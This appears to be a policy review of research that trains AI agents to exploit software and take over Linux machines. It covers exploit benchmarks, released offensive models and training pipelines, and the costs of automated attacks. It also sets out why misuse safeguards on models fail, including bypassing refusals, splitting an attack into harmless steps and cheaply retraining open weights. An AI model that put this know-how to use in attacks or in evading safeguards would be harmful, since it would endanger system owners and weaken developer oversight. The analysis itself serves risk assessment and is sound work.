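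Lee and Brumley use ExploitBench to show where agents get stuck. The benchmark contains 41 known bugs in the V8 engine and gives credit for each stage an agent reaches on the way to an attack, with the engine's normal defences switched on. The agent gets a description of the bug and the fix for it. The table gives the number of bugs on which each model reached a stage in at least one of three runs.

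| Model | Runs the faulty code | Triggers the bug | Controls some memory inside the engine's sandbox | Gets past the sandbox | Runs its own code |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 41 | 37 | 35 | 21 | 18 |
| GPT-5.5 | 41 | 27 | 13 | 2 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 41 | 24 | 12 | 0 | 0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 40 | 23 | 16 | 0 | 0 |
| GLM-5.1 | 38 | 13 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 41 | 16 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

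GPT-5.5 also ran its own code on one bug when it used OpenAI's own command-line scaffold. Among the publicly available models, skill at triggering bugs was a poor predictor of success in the later stages. Kimi K2.6 triggered more bugs than GLM-5.1 but never gained control of memory. Mythos Preview, by contrast, ran its own code on 18 of the 21 bugs where it got past the sandbox.

These results are from May 2026, and newer models have advanced. However, a model can still be better than another at triggering faults but worse at building attacks. Among Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.6 models, Flash slightly outscored Pro on CyberGym but reached only about a third of Pro's score on ExploitGym. If a group trains an agent to trigger faults and reports only a CyberGym score, readers therefore can't tell how much the agent has improved at building attacks.

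### Targets that nobody defends

A working exploit is only part of an intrusion. In all of these tests, someone has already chosen the target and knows that it contains a weakness. In CyberGym's hardest setting and in CyberGym-E2E, the agent must find the fault itself, and agents have found some previously unknown vulnerabilities. But the agent still starts with the program's source code and the knowledge that it contains a fault. An intruder may have neither, and may spend most of the effort on systems with no usable weakness.

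None of the benchmarks discussed here includes a security team that watches the network, blocks an account or disconnects a machine during the attempt. CTFusion's live competitions come closest to testing agents on unfamiliar problems, but they leave out the format in which teams defend their own machines while attacking others. The tests also stop early. PrivEsc-LLM's test ends when the agent controls one Linux machine, whereas an intruder in a company network may have to get through many more without losing access.

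ExploitBench and ExploitGym give no credit for stealth. ExploitBench lets an agent submit attacks as often as it likes within its 300 turns, and ExploitGym lets it reset the target to a clean state whenever it wants. An agent can crash a program fifty times and still get full marks for the attempt that works, whereas on a monitored system the first crash might alert the defenders.

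## What the authors released and how they justified it

Normann and colleagues published a finished agent that takes over Linux machines, while Cyber-Zero and CTF-Dojo provide software for producing training data and leave users to train the agents themselves. All four groups discussed here describe their purpose as defensive, but most of their precautions applied to the experiments and do little to control how people use the released files.

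### What is public

The Cyber-Zero and CTF-Dojo rows follow the instructions in the project repositories, and the other rows follow what the papers announce.

| Project | Code | Tasks or environments | Trajectories | Trained models | Licence and access |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber-Zero | Yes, with the EnIGMA+ scaffold | Three repaired test sets | None offered; users generate their own | None offered | Non-commercial licence (CC BY-NC 4.0) |
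| CTF-Dojo | Yes | Users build them from the pwn.college archive | None offered; users collect their own | None offered | Non-commercial licence (CC BY-NC 4.0) |
| CyberForge | Announced | Announced: 1,034 inserted faults, each with a trigger | Not listed separately | Not mentioned | No conditions stated |
| CyberFactory | Announced | Announced | Not listed separately | OpenAegis, announced | Users of the model "should be verified" |
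| PrivEsc-LLM | Announced | Announced | Announced | Announced | No conditions stated |

Zhuo and colleagues explain in the Cyber-Zero README how to generate, filter and reformat simulated sessions, but they link to neither the 9,464 sessions they trained on nor the resulting models. The README for *Training Software Agents to Find Vulnerabilities with CTF-Dojo* is similar, and its last step is to run the scaffold and collect trajectories. Anyone who wants an agent from either project has to supply a teacher model and the computing power for training. Neither paper presents the models' absence as a precaution, so there may be other reasons for it.

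In the CTF-Dojo paper, Zhuo and colleagues promise to release the code under an open-source licence. A licence that forbids commercial use does not meet the usual definition of open source. It is also a poor safeguard, because criminals have little reason to respect it and it prevents security companies from building paid products on the code.

PrivEsc-LLM is the most complete release. The paper announces code, configurations, datasets, models and recorded test runs, on GitHub and Zenodo, a research data archive. The model takes up 8 GB and runs on a single consumer graphics card.

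OpenAegis is harder to classify. Yang and colleagues announce its release in their abstract, then add in a footnote that the model carries risks and that users "should be verified on intended usage". They do not say who would verify users or what users would have to show, so the paper does not establish that anyone is checked before downloading the model. Even a strict check would control only the first download, because a verified user could share copies of the files. The training tasks have no such condition, so someone refused the model could use them to train another, although Yang and colleagues needed 256 GPUs to train theirs.

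Releases like these are hard to withdraw. Another GitHub user already has a copy of the CTF-Dojo repository, so deleting the original would not make the code unavailable.

### Training data for defenders

Lbath and colleagues make the most direct argument for release. They argue that an attacker can keep trying and needs only one weakness, while a defender has to secure a whole, growing codebase. They expect the balance to shift toward defenders only when automated detection and repair become dependable, and they see the shortage of runnable training data as the main obstacle. They want a model that defenders can run and adapt themselves. Five of the seven authors list NIST as an affiliation, though the paper does not present the argument as the institute's policy.

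The CyberForge student models support this argument, because they learned to repair programs. But each environment also includes an input that triggers the fault, so the same files would train a model to trigger faults if the verifier rewarded such inputs instead of working patches. Lbath and colleagues list both tasks when they compare CyberForge with earlier datasets.

The ethical statement by Lbath and colleagues doesn't discuss whether CyberForge could also help someone slip a weakness into an open-source program. Its agents insert faults that a project's own tests don't detect, which is what that person would need to do. A malicious contributor would still have to get the change past human reviewers, and Lbath and colleagues report no test of how often reviewers would notice.

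The statement does describe two real limits on harm. First, CyberForge's faults are synthetic, so the released triggers do not expose unknown bugs in deployed software. CyberFactory's tasks, by contrast, come from real vulnerabilities, which may still be open on machines that nobody has updated. Second, a CyberForge trigger shows that a fault is reachable but carries no malicious payload. This second limit restricts what the dataset contains more than what people can build with it. ExploitGym turned hundreds of CyberGym tasks, which also end with a triggering input, into tasks that require a working attack.

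The defensive claims of the other projects depend more on who uses the material. In both the Cyber-Zero and CTF-Dojo papers, Zhuo and colleagues expect developers to use agents like theirs for penetration testing, but the training tasks are offensive. Yang and colleagues named OpenAegis after the shield of Zeus and Athena to signal a defensive purpose, but the only security skill they measured was triggering faults, which is also useful to attackers.

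PrivEsc-LLM has a similar gap in its evidence, because all 12 machines in its test have a weakness that leads to full control. Normann and colleagues acknowledge that they did not measure false reports of vulnerabilities, or whether the agent stops when it meets a well-secured machine. An intruder can ignore a false lead, but a company checking a thousand secure machines would have to investigate every false alarm. The test is therefore better evidence that the agent would help an intruder than that it would help such a company.

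### Capability that already exists

Lbath and colleagues also argue that their work does not introduce new capabilities because other models already have similar ones. On SEC-bench, this is true mainly of a closed model, GPT-5.4-mini, which their best student nearly matched. The model they started from, which anyone can download, scored 14.7 points lower than the student. GPT-5.4-mini runs on OpenAI's servers, where the company can watch for abuse and close accounts, but it could not do this for a similarly capable model running on someone's own computer.

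The argument is stronger for OpenAegis, because Xiaomi's general-purpose open models scored far higher than it did on CyberGym. The test conditions differed, but an attacker choosing among downloadable models would have little reason to pick OpenAegis for the task CyberGym tests.

The PrivEsc-LLM paper has enough comparisons to estimate what the release adds. All the language models in this table had 20 rounds per attempt.

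| Attacker | Success on the 12 machines | Availability |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Flash (the teacher) | 99.2% | Downloadable, but about 160 GB |
| PrivEsc-LLM | 93.3% | Downloadable, runs on one consumer card |
| Gemma 4 31B | 80.8% | Downloadable, runs on one consumer card |
| A professional penetration tester | About 75% | Seven years' experience, about five minutes per machine |
| Traditional automated tools | 8–25% | Not language models |

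The last two rows come from earlier work with different limits on time and tools, so they are only a rough guide. A person with one consumer graphics card gains 12.5 percentage points over Gemma, while someone who can run the teacher model gains nothing in reliability. In their ethics section, Normann and colleagues similarly describe their contribution as acting more reliably on weaknesses that are already public, and they introduce no new attack techniques.

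If a capability is already available, defenders have it too, so releasing it again helps them less. Lbath and colleagues' case for release therefore depends on defenders lacking something that attackers have. Most plausibly, that is a model that defenders can adapt to their own code, but attackers could adapt it too.

Releasing a training pipeline should be judged separately from releasing a model. A released model will eventually be out of date, but users can rerun CTF-Dojo or CyberFactory with stronger teacher and student models. The argument that other models can already do the same things is therefore a better justification for releasing a particular model than for releasing a pipeline that can train newer ones.

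### Keeping sensitive data at home

Normann and colleagues argue for small local models mainly on privacy grounds. An agent that examines a company's machines reads passwords, configuration files and details of weaknesses. If the model runs on an outside provider's servers, the provider may log and keep this material, and it may leak. If the provider later trains on the data, outsiders may be able to extract parts of it from the new model. A local model avoids these risks. It also lets other researchers rerun experiments, which is difficult when a provider changes or withdraws a model.

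This is a good reason for a hospital or a bank to have the model's weights on its own computers, but a weaker reason for everyone to have them, since the developers could give the weights only to organizations they had checked. Local use also hides an intruder's activity from the provider, which could otherwise notice an attack in the same logs that put customers' data at risk.

The argument for reproducible research supports publication more directly, because nobody can predict which researcher will find an error in a paper. But reviewers could check much of this work using the code, environments and recorded attempts, without the final model. Normann and colleagues released all four and do not discuss a partial release.

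The authors list three precautions: they used only documented misconfigurations, kept the agents in isolated containers, and touched no live systems belonging to others. These are sensible for running the experiments, but they don't restrict someone who downloads the model and uses it against another person's machine.

### Lowering a barrier that is about to fall

In the Cyber-Zero paper, Zhuo and colleagues acknowledge that training without running targets may make it easier to build agents for attack as well as defence. CTF-Dojo states more bluntly that its approach lowers the technical barrier to training powerful agents. Both papers describe wide access to such capabilities as "imminent".

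The barrier is easiest to measure for CTF-Dojo. Setting up its 658 challenges by hand could take an expert more than 16 working weeks, at an hour per challenge, while CTF-Forge does it in minutes. A well-funded criminal group could pay for that work, so the saving matters most to people with less money, including students, small security firms and less organized attackers.

The two claims are compatible if release brings forward something that would have happened anyway. Suppose another group would have published equivalent tools d months later. Let B be the benefit to defenders from each month of access, and H the harm from attackers. As a rough model, release then changes the total by

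d × (B − H)

If d is three months instead of twelve, the benefit and the harm are both a quarter as large. Inevitability therefore lowers the stakes, but whether release is a good idea still depends on whether B is larger than H, and neither paper estimates B or H.

The main evidence that wide access is imminent is Zhuo and colleagues' own success. This is reasonable evidence, because they worked from public challenges, public writeups and open-weight models that others could also obtain. But each group that publishes its tools helps bring about the wide access it predicts. If every group reasons that someone else would publish anyway, all of them will publish, even if they would prefer that nobody did.

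In both statements, Zhuo and colleagues conclude that open research strengthens security if it comes with safeguards, which they call "appropriate" in one paper and "thoughtful" in the other. They don't name any safeguards in either statement. They call for researchers, developers and safety organizations to work together, but don't describe anything they did themselves before releasing the code.

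### The argument for teaching agents to hack

Six months after those papers, their first author helped write a much fuller defence of offensive research. *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack* (Zhuo, Ding and colleagues, 2026) argues that defenders have long relied on a shortage of skilled attackers. A tailored attack can take months, so attackers have focused on a few valuable targets or used crude automated tools against many.

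The paper considers an attacker who wants money, has access to the best agents, and is limited mainly by human labour. This attacker cares about total profit and can tolerate many failures. In symbols, N attempts that each cost c, succeed with probability p and bring in v per success earn

N × (pv − c)

An attack is profitable when its probability of success, p, is greater than c/v, where c is the cost per attempt and v is the value of the target to the attacker. Suppose a small shop is worth $500 to a thief. If a human expert costs $2,000 per attempt, attacking the shop is never profitable. At $1 per attempt, an agent is profitable if more than one in 500 attempts succeeds, so even an agent that usually fails can make money.

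Zhuo and colleagues expect the greatest change for small or neglected systems, such as embedded devices and niche web services, which have not been worth a specialist's time. They also expect attackers to get more from each break-in. Ransomware attackers have treated most victims alike because studying each one was too expensive, whereas an agent can read a victim's documents and look for what is most valuable.

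They then examine five ways in which AI developers try to prevent misuse:

| Safeguard | Intended effect | Why Zhuo and colleagues think it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Filtering training data | The model never sees malware or leaked credentials | Attacks can come from general reasoning, and an agent can look up what it lacks |
| Safety training | The model refuses harmful requests | Users find ways around refusals, split an attack into harmless steps, or retrain the model cheaply |
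| Changing the model's internal representations | Harmful behaviour becomes less likely | The changes may not hold in new situations and are hard to verify |
| Filtering requests and answers | Harmful text gets blocked | Each step may look harmless, and self-hosted models may have no monitoring |
| Controlling access | The developer can watch users and cut them off | Open weights escape all control, and closed models can leak or be copied |

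Several of these failures happen because the attacker has the model's weights. Zhuo and colleagues conclude that capable attackers will exist whatever responsible developers do, and that defenders must learn in advance how such attackers will behave. A reader could instead take the table as a case for keeping strong models closed.

They propose that researchers build benchmarks covering a whole attack, including steps that current tests leave out, such as chaining exploits and controlling compromised machines. They also propose moving from agents that follow expert-designed workflows to agents trained in security environments, an approach they call underexplored. Finally, they say developers should govern the resulting agents strictly.

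Under the governance proposal, developers would test every version of an offensive agent and assign it to a tier that determines where it may operate. The agents would work only in audited cyber ranges, which are realistic copies of computer networks with no route to the internet, and every action would be recorded in a log that nobody can alter unnoticed. Their findings would become patches, tests and training material for separate defensive agents, which would be the only agents deployed outside the ranges.

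### The objections in the position paper

Zhuo and colleagues consider three objections, one of which is that expert-level hacking may be too hard to teach. Realistic attack data is scarce, partly because publishing it raises ethical problems. Agents also still rely more on general commands than on specialist security tools, and attackers keep changing their methods. Zhuo and colleagues accept these difficulties and call for machine-learning and security researchers to work together. They add that if the training succeeds, making sure only responsible people can use the agents will be a harder problem. They suggest access controls because safety training alone may not be enough.

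Another objection is that criminals may not want tools that are expensive, unpredictable and easy to detect. The authors reply that phishing kits and exploit frameworks spread even though they were also unreliable at first, and that automating part of an attack can be enough to make it profitable. This reply is persuasive for attacks on many small targets, where the attacker loses little if one fails, but less so for an intruder who needs to stay hidden in one particular network.

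The last objection is that progress in AI might stall. Zhuo and colleagues answer that planning on a stall would be reckless and that current models already strain existing defences. Later results have strengthened this answer. The paper's best CyberGym result, from February 2026, is 28.9%, and Xiaomi's open models have since scored far higher.

The most important objection to the releases in this section is that publishing offensive training material might help attackers more than defenders. It is not one of the three, but the paper contains support for it. Zhuo and colleagues cite 2025 work by Potter and colleagues and by Carlini and colleagues as suggesting that AI agents will benefit attackers more.

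### The releases against the paper's own rules

The proposed rules are stricter than anything the five projects did. They would forbid letting people download an offensive agent such as PrivEsc-LLM and run it outside an audited range. OpenAegis is not purely defensive, because it trained on both triggering and repairing faults, though verifying its users would be a step towards tiered access. The CyberForge student models for repair come closest to what the paper would allow.

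The rules don't cover Cyber-Zero and CTF-Dojo, because they apply to trained agents and not to the code or environments that produce them. A person who downloads CTF-Dojo can train an offensive agent on a private machine, without tiered access or logging. Zhuo and colleagues cite both projects as progress on the shortage of training data but don't discuss whether such material needs its own controls.

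The plan to release only defensive agents also conflicts with the authors' argument, earlier in the paper, that attackers can cheaply remove a model's safety training once they have its weights. The same attackers could retrain a defensive agent, which would already be able to find a vulnerability and explain its cause. None of the training studies has measured how much work this would save them.

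The authors' doubts about access controls also apply to their own proposal, since an agent in a cyber range can leak like any other closed model. They could fairly reply that a model with no outside users is easier to guard than one that serves millions, but they would then be conceding that controlling access can work, at least for a time.

### Keeping the strongest models closed

Anthropic has been more cautious with Claude Mythos, keeping the model's weights private and restricting who may use it. The papers that argue for open models contain some of the best evidence that a model can help defenders without its developer publishing the weights. Lbath and colleagues mention thousands of previously unknown vulnerabilities that Mythos found in operating systems and browsers. Normann and colleagues cite an account by Mozilla, the maker of the Firefox browser, of its work with Claude Mythos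 Preview. Firefox received 20 to 30 security fixes a month in 2025 and 423 in April 2026, and AI agents had found most of the underlying problems.

A company that runs its own model can also respond to abuse. The position paper cites a 2025 report by Anthropic on how it disrupted an espionage campaign that used AI. This kind of response isn't possible with PrivEsc-LLM, because nobody can suspend a copy of it.

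The open projects are right that restricted access has drawbacks. The developer decides which defenders get help, and a large browser maker is a more obvious choice than a volunteer who maintains a small library. Defenders without access cannot study how the model works or adapt it to their own software, and those with access may have to send sensitive data to the developer. If attackers have strong open models anyway, the defenders left out lose most.

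A group has options between publishing everything and publishing nothing. It could publish its environments and test results but give the trained agent only to organizations it has checked, which could then run it privately. It could delay the public release to give maintainers a head start or, as CyberForge already does, publish synthetic faults instead of triggers for real ones. The first two options would slow down some legitimate researchers, and a checked organization could still leak the model, but they would provide most of what the five papers say defenders should have.

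## What the results imply for the spread of attack capability

Whether published training material spreads attack capability depends on how much it lowers the cost of training, whether the trained model outperforms models that are already available to download, and whether its advantage carries over to real targets. A release can matter in one of these ways but not another. For example, PrivEsc-LLM was cheap to train, but it performs worse than its teacher model, which can itself be downloaded.

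### What the training bills leave out

Reported budgets range from under $40 to millions of dollars. At the low end, Wei, Stroebl and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents*, asked how far an attacker could improve an agent with eight hours on an H100, a GPU used in data centres. At the high end, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, assumed an attacker with at least a million dollars' worth of GPU time. They work at OpenAI and, before the company released its open-weight model gpt-oss, wanted to know how dangerous someone could make it.

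| Project | Reported figure | What it covers | What it omits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dynamic Risk Assessments | Under $36 | Improving one agent through retries, better prompts or a little training | The original model, the scaffold and the practice tasks |
| PrivEsc-LLM | $121.08 | The SFT run and the part of the RLVR run that led to the final model | Teacher trajectories, rejected designs, tuning and testing |
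| CyberForge | One H200 GPU | Training a student | The length of the run, the inserted faults and the teacher trajectories |
| OpenAegis | 256 GPUs | Training a student with 397 billion parameters | The length of the run, the tasks and the teacher's attempts |
| MiMo-V2.6-Pro | $2.6 million | Reinforcement learning in all subjects, with security as 4% of the mix | All earlier training |
| gpt-oss study | Seven figures (assumed) | Further training by a well-funded attacker | The original model and the work of collecting data |

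None of these figures includes salaries. The most exact is from Normann and colleagues, who multiplied 13.2 hours on four H100s by a rental price of $2.29 per GPU-hour:

13.2 × 4 × $2.29 ≈ $121

The reported cost covers one SFT run and the first 300 steps of one reinforcement learning run. To find the recipe, however, the researchers trained with four different rewards for 1,000 steps each. At the same price per step, those four runs would cost about $1,400, more than eleven times the reported cost. The researchers also trained six SFT students to compare kinds of trajectory and ran further experiments to choose the training settings.

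CyberForge's single GPU is similarly incomplete. Lbath and colleagues could train on one GPU only after generating 1,034 working faults and collecting successful repairs.

Yang and colleagues used a cluster of 256 GPUs. If these were H100s at the rate Normann and colleagues paid, the cluster would cost about $586 an hour, or $14,000 for each day of training. Xiaomi gives a total cost of $2.6 million for MiMo-V2.6-Pro. Security tasks were 4% of the tasks, so they would account for about $100,000 if each cost as much as the others, but the cost per task probably varies a lot between subjects.

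The missing items matter because the releases give most of them away. A newcomer who downloads PrivEsc-LLM's machine generators, datasets and settings doesn't have to repeat the failed experiments, so their real training cost is close to $121. Anyone starting without those files would spend much more, mostly on expert time, so the low headline costs are partly a result of publication.

### What $36 can buy

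Wei and colleagues gave their attacker no access to a stronger model or outside knowledge. The agent ran on Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, an open-weight model, and solved 58% of 36 InterCode-CTF tasks with one attempt per task. Within eight GPU-hours, its score rose to at least 81%, a relative increase of more than 40%.

The most effective method involved no training. After each failure, the model read the record of its attempt and rewrote the advice in its own prompt. The budget allowed up to 15 such rounds per task, or 33 plain retries. The 40% gain compares a score from one attempt with a score from several, so it is not comparable with CTF-Dojo's gain in Pass@1. An attacker who can retry benefits from this method, but the agent's first attempt is no better than before.

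Wei and colleagues also tried self-training. The model attempted 54 practice tasks, and they fine-tuned it on its 33 successful trajectories. Collecting the data, training and testing took 7.1 GPU-hours, or about $32 at the same rate. The trained model did better than the original on the 36 test tasks, both on the first attempt and with retries. When they trained it for twice as long, its solutions became less varied, so retries helped less.

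An attacker with practice tasks and a verifier can thus improve an agent slightly for the price of a meal. Wei and colleagues assume that the attacker gets these tasks by studying a target and building a copy of it. A public collection of environments could save some of that work if its tasks resemble the target.

### A much larger budget and a small gain

Wallace and colleagues had OpenAI's own reinforcement learning methods and far more computing power. They trained gpt-oss on 264 CTF challenges, mostly from high-school and university competitions, and tested it on professional ones. The agent could search the web during training, but the researchers blocked sites that contained solutions.

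The model's score on the professional challenges rose slightly, by less than the margin of error, and every version stayed below o3, a closed OpenAI model. Neither supervised fine-tuning on successful attempts by a stronger OpenAI model nor letting the agent choose among several possible next steps added more than four percentage points.

The researchers give two reasons for the small gain. First, training a model to stop refusing harmful requests had helped in their parallel biology experiments, but gpt-oss had never refused the security tasks. Second, most of its remaining failures came from weak general skills, such as managing time badly, misusing tools or abandoning a promising approach too early, and OpenAI had already trained it extensively on such skills before the experiment.

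CTF-Dojo's students may have gained more because they started out worse as agents. But this can't explain every case. OpenAegis gained 28.5 points on CyberGym from a fairly recent base model, and Xiaomi's 9-billion-parameter model gained 41 points on the company's own vulnerability tests. Both were trained on tasks much like those in the test, while gpt-oss was trained on easier challenges than those it was tested on.

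The training data may have been the main limit on the gpt-oss result. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that their collection was small, covered only some skills and included no previously unknown vulnerabilities in real software. If that is why the training achieved so little, a large budget is not enough without suitable tasks, which CyberFactory and CyberForge supply. The result is reassuring about gpt-oss in August 2025, but much less so about a similar model trained on the material available today.

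The study also doesn't show whether the trained gpt-oss would have beaten other open-weight models at hacking. Wallace and colleagues compared it with three such models on biology, but their only outside comparison on security was o3.

### Specialised models against general ones

A fair comparison uses models available at about the same time, so the table pairs each specialised model with the best-scoring downloadable general model its developers tested alongside it. All scores are percentages.

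| Specialised model | Test | Its score | General model | General model's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CTF-Dojo, 32B (2025) | 323 CTF tasks | 31.9 | DeepSeek-V3-0324 | 30.3 |
| Cyber-Zero, 32B (2025) | 323 CTF tasks | 33.4 | DeepSeek-V3-0324 | 30.3 |
| OpenAegis (2026) | CyberGym, one hour per task | 58.1 | Kimi K2.7 | 51.7 |
| PrivEsc-LLM (2026) | 12 Linux machines | 93.3 | DeepSeek V4 Flash | 99.2 |

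The two 2025 student models lead by five and ten tasks out of 323, which could be chance. OpenAegis's 6.4-point lead is too large to be chance if Yang and colleagues ran all 1,507 tasks, but it may depend on how each model handled long sessions. PrivEsc-LLM scores below its teacher, although it fails only on the Docker host.

The specialised models have a clearer advantage in being smaller. Kimi K2.7 is about two and a half times the size of OpenAegis, and DeepSeek V4 Flash is twenty times the size of PrivEsc-LLM. So far, specialised training has mostly let people get similar results from smaller models, and has done less to raise the best score a downloadable model can reach. The reduction in size still matters for the spread of capability, because far more people own a gaming computer than a server with several data-centre GPUs.

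### How quickly general models catch up

By August 2026, general models were solving CTF challenges at a much higher rate than the 2025 students. In the audit by Milner and colleagues, six general models recovered the flag in 1,056 of 1,435 attempts, or 74%, whereas Cyber-Zero's best student had solved 33.4% of its test tasks. The comparison is rough, because the two sets of challenges overlap only in part and some of the six models are closed. The general models' rate is still 54% if only flags backed by an observed attack are counted.

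Smaller general models have improved too. García-Carrasco, Sanchis and colleagues (2026), in *Analysis of Local Open-Weight LLM Agents on Vulnerability-Reproduction Tasks*, tested twelve versions of Alibaba's Qwen models on ten CyberGym tasks, with three runs per task. They used the models as released, without any security training of their own, and ran each on a single graphics card. These are some of the results:

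| Model | Parameters | Size of the weights | Runs solved, of 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 | 4 billion | 8 GB | 14 |
| Qwen3.5 | 9 billion | 18 GB | 12 |
| Qwen3.5 | 27 billion | 54 GB | 18 |
| Qwen3.5, compressed | 27 billion | 14 GB | 19 |
| Qwen3.6 | 27 billion | 54 GB | 21 |
| Qwen3.8 | 27 billion | 54 GB | 21 |

Every version solved most of the six easier tasks, and the larger models did better only on the other four. Compression barely changed the number of runs solved. García-Carrasco and colleagues used a card with 96 GB of memory, three times as much as the consumer card that ran PrivEsc-LLM, but the compressed 27B model should also fit on the smaller card.

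The best result is 70% (21 of 30 runs), while the best agent of 2025 solved 22.0% of CyberGym. These figures are not directly comparable, because the ten tasks were chosen to mix easy and hard ones and each run could last two hours, twice CyberGym's usual limit. Even so, in 2025 models tuned for software engineering solved at most 2.0% of the full benchmark, so small models have probably improved. Running the CTF-Dojo and Cyber-Zero students on the same ten tasks would show by how much.

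The failed runs suggest that specialised training could still help. In almost every run that García-Carrasco and colleagues examined, including the failures, the model named the vulnerable function and correctly explained the fault. Failed runs usually lacked an input that triggered the fault. CyberFactory and the tasks that Xiaomi released let agents practise producing such inputs.

Xiaomi's small model, which was trained from the 9-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 in the table, supports the same conclusion. Its 41-point gain shows that someone who has a small general model's weights can train it to score higher than it originally did.

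### Half a year behind the closed models

Open-weight models follow the best closed ones fairly closely. In *Open-weight models*, Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, puts the lag in cyber capabilities at six to seven months as of October 16, 2026. The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) ran its own tests for *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* and found that GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro performed about as well as closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025, the lag had been six to ten months.

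These estimates put an upper bound on how much sooner a specialised release can make an attack capability available in an open model. If a closed model reaches some level of hacking skill today and general open models will reach it in six months, a specialised open model can bring that date forward by six months at most. The bound would not hold for a specialised model that did something no closed model could do, but none of the student models in this field has come close to that.

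The actual saving may be smaller. On Epoch AI's index of general capability, open models have trailed closed ones by an average of four months since January 2026. Their lag in security is two to three months longer. The two estimates rest on different tests, so the difference may not be meaningful, but it could reflect security training that closed developers do and open ones don't. If so, public training material might shorten the lag by only those two or three months.

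The estimates also cover only the leading open models, most of which are too large for a home computer. Small models presumably lag further behind, so a release like PrivEsc-LLM may bring a capability to ordinary hardware more than six months sooner than it would otherwise arrive. But its lead over Gemma 4 31B, which fits on the same consumer graphics card, was modest.

### Whether the gain matters outside a test

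Training matters most when an attacker gets few chances. Wei and colleagues distinguish targets that an attacker can reset or copy, such as a program on the attacker's own computer, from those that remember earlier attempts, such as a login page that locks an account after several wrong passwords. Suppose training doubles an agent's chance of success per attempt from 20% to 40%. If the attempts are independent, its chance of succeeding at least once is:

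| Attempts allowed | Before training | After training | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20.0% | 40.0% | 20.0 points |
| 3 | 48.8% | 78.4% | 29.6 points |
| 10 | 89.3% | 99.4% | 10.1 points |
| 30 | 99.9% | almost 100% | 0.1 points |

With thirty attempts, the untrained agent does almost as well as the trained one. Someone looking for faults in a downloaded program can make thousands of attempts without anyone noticing, so training mainly saves them time and money. An intruder on a monitored network may get only one or two chances, so a more reliable agent is much more useful to them. The table assumes that every attempt could succeed, but in practice a model cannot complete some tasks however often it tries.

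Wallace and colleagues estimated that gpt-oss would need 367 attempts per challenge to solve 75% of their professional CTF challenges at least once. They think a well-funded group searching open-source code on its own machines could make that many attempts, but that needing so many would probably deter anyone trying to stay hidden on a live system.

The models were also tested on five simulated networks, where an agent has to explore and chain several steps together. No model completed any of them without hints, including o3 and the version of gpt-oss trained on CTF challenges. This is direct evidence that practice on CTF challenges does not necessarily carry over to longer operations, although the tests date from 2025 and current models are much stronger.

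General models have since produced attacks on widely used software. In October 2026, Epoch AI reported that in its own research GLM 5.3 had turned security fixes into working exploits for six Firefox releases, at roughly $1,000 each. The fixes were already public, but users had not yet received them. The result shows that an attacker with a general model could exploit the gap between a fix's publication and its delivery, but it does not measure what the specialised releases add.

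The papers on CTF-Dojo, PrivEsc-LLM and the other releases cannot show whether people have used the material in real attacks or to defend real systems, because they were published with the material or before it. That evidence would have to come from incident reports that identify the model, or from companies that use it. Attacks would be especially hard to document, since a model running on an intruder's own computer leaves no record with a provider. A lack of known cases would therefore be weak evidence that nobody has used the material. The best-documented examples of real use involve closed models, such as Mozilla's work on Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview.

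### The case that release speeds diffusion

The hardest parts of the training projects were building working targets, writing verifiers that agents can't cheat, and finding out which data and rewards help. Once a group publishes this work, anyone can apply it to a newer model. Xiaomi has gone furthest, releasing about 1,000 security tasks with verifiers, its reinforcement learning software, and a 9B model that had already been through SFT, so a newcomer can start from the last stage of training.

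Training also makes a small model easier for an inexperienced attacker to use, because the attacker doesn't need to know how to word the instructions well. When Normann and colleagues tested three versions of the instructions, the untrained 4B model's success rate ranged from 21.7% to 42.1%, while the trained model, PrivEsc-LLM, stayed between 88.3% and 91.7%. Gemma 4 31B was nearly as stable, at 77.1% to 82.5%, so a larger model may offer the same convenience without the training.

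The low running costs could matter for attacks on many small targets. Normann and colleagues estimate that PrivEsc-LLM costs about a fifth of a cent per successful takeover, compared with about 18 cents for Claude Opus 4.7. At that price, computing costs would hardly limit how many machines an attacker could try. The limit would be getting access to an ordinary user account on each machine, which PrivEsc-LLM needs to start.

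Wallace and colleagues warn that a series of open releases may gradually reach a dangerous level even if each one adds little to what is already available. A developer who compares a new model only with existing open models would approve every release in the series. The same reasoning applies to training material, where each group can justify its release by pointing to the previous group's.

### The case that release adds little

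An attacker can download a capable general model, and has little need to train one for hacking if a stronger one will already help. According to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, the nonprofit SaferAI found that GLM-5.2 refused none of the offensive security tasks it was set. The Decoder, reporting on the AISI analysis, adds that open models are much cheaper to run than closed ones and that their safeguards are easy to bypass.

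In *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, Uren (2026) agrees with the cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of five English-speaking countries, that it is no longer possible to confine powerful hacking capabilities to people with good intentions. If this is true of models as strong as GLM-5.2, it is even more true of a 4B model that can take over a Linux machine only when it already has access to it.

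The costs also give attackers little reason to train. DeepSeek V4 Flash, PrivEsc-LLM's teacher, costs about half a cent per successful takeover. The student saves about a quarter of a cent each time:

$121.08 / ($0.00469 − $0.00213) ≈ 47,000

An attacker who repeated PrivEsc-LLM's training would need about 47,000 successful takeovers to recover its cost. Normann and colleagues put the figure at about 700 because they compare the model with Claude Opus 4.7, which is far more expensive. An attacker who downloads PrivEsc-LLM has no training cost to recover, but saves only that quarter of a cent per takeover. The remaining reason to prefer PrivEsc-LLM is that it runs unobserved on cheap hardware.

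Someone with a small budget may gain more from better prompts and more attempts than from training. Wei and colleagues found this with a budget of eight GPU-hours, at least where the attacker could retry. Wallace and colleagues found that even a large training effort does not necessarily help much.

This case is stronger for finished models than for environments and training code, which people can reuse with each new general model. An experiment could measure how much time the release saves. Two equally skilled teams would get the same base model and budget, but only one would get the published environments and code. The experiment would compare how long each team took to reach a given score on new tasks.
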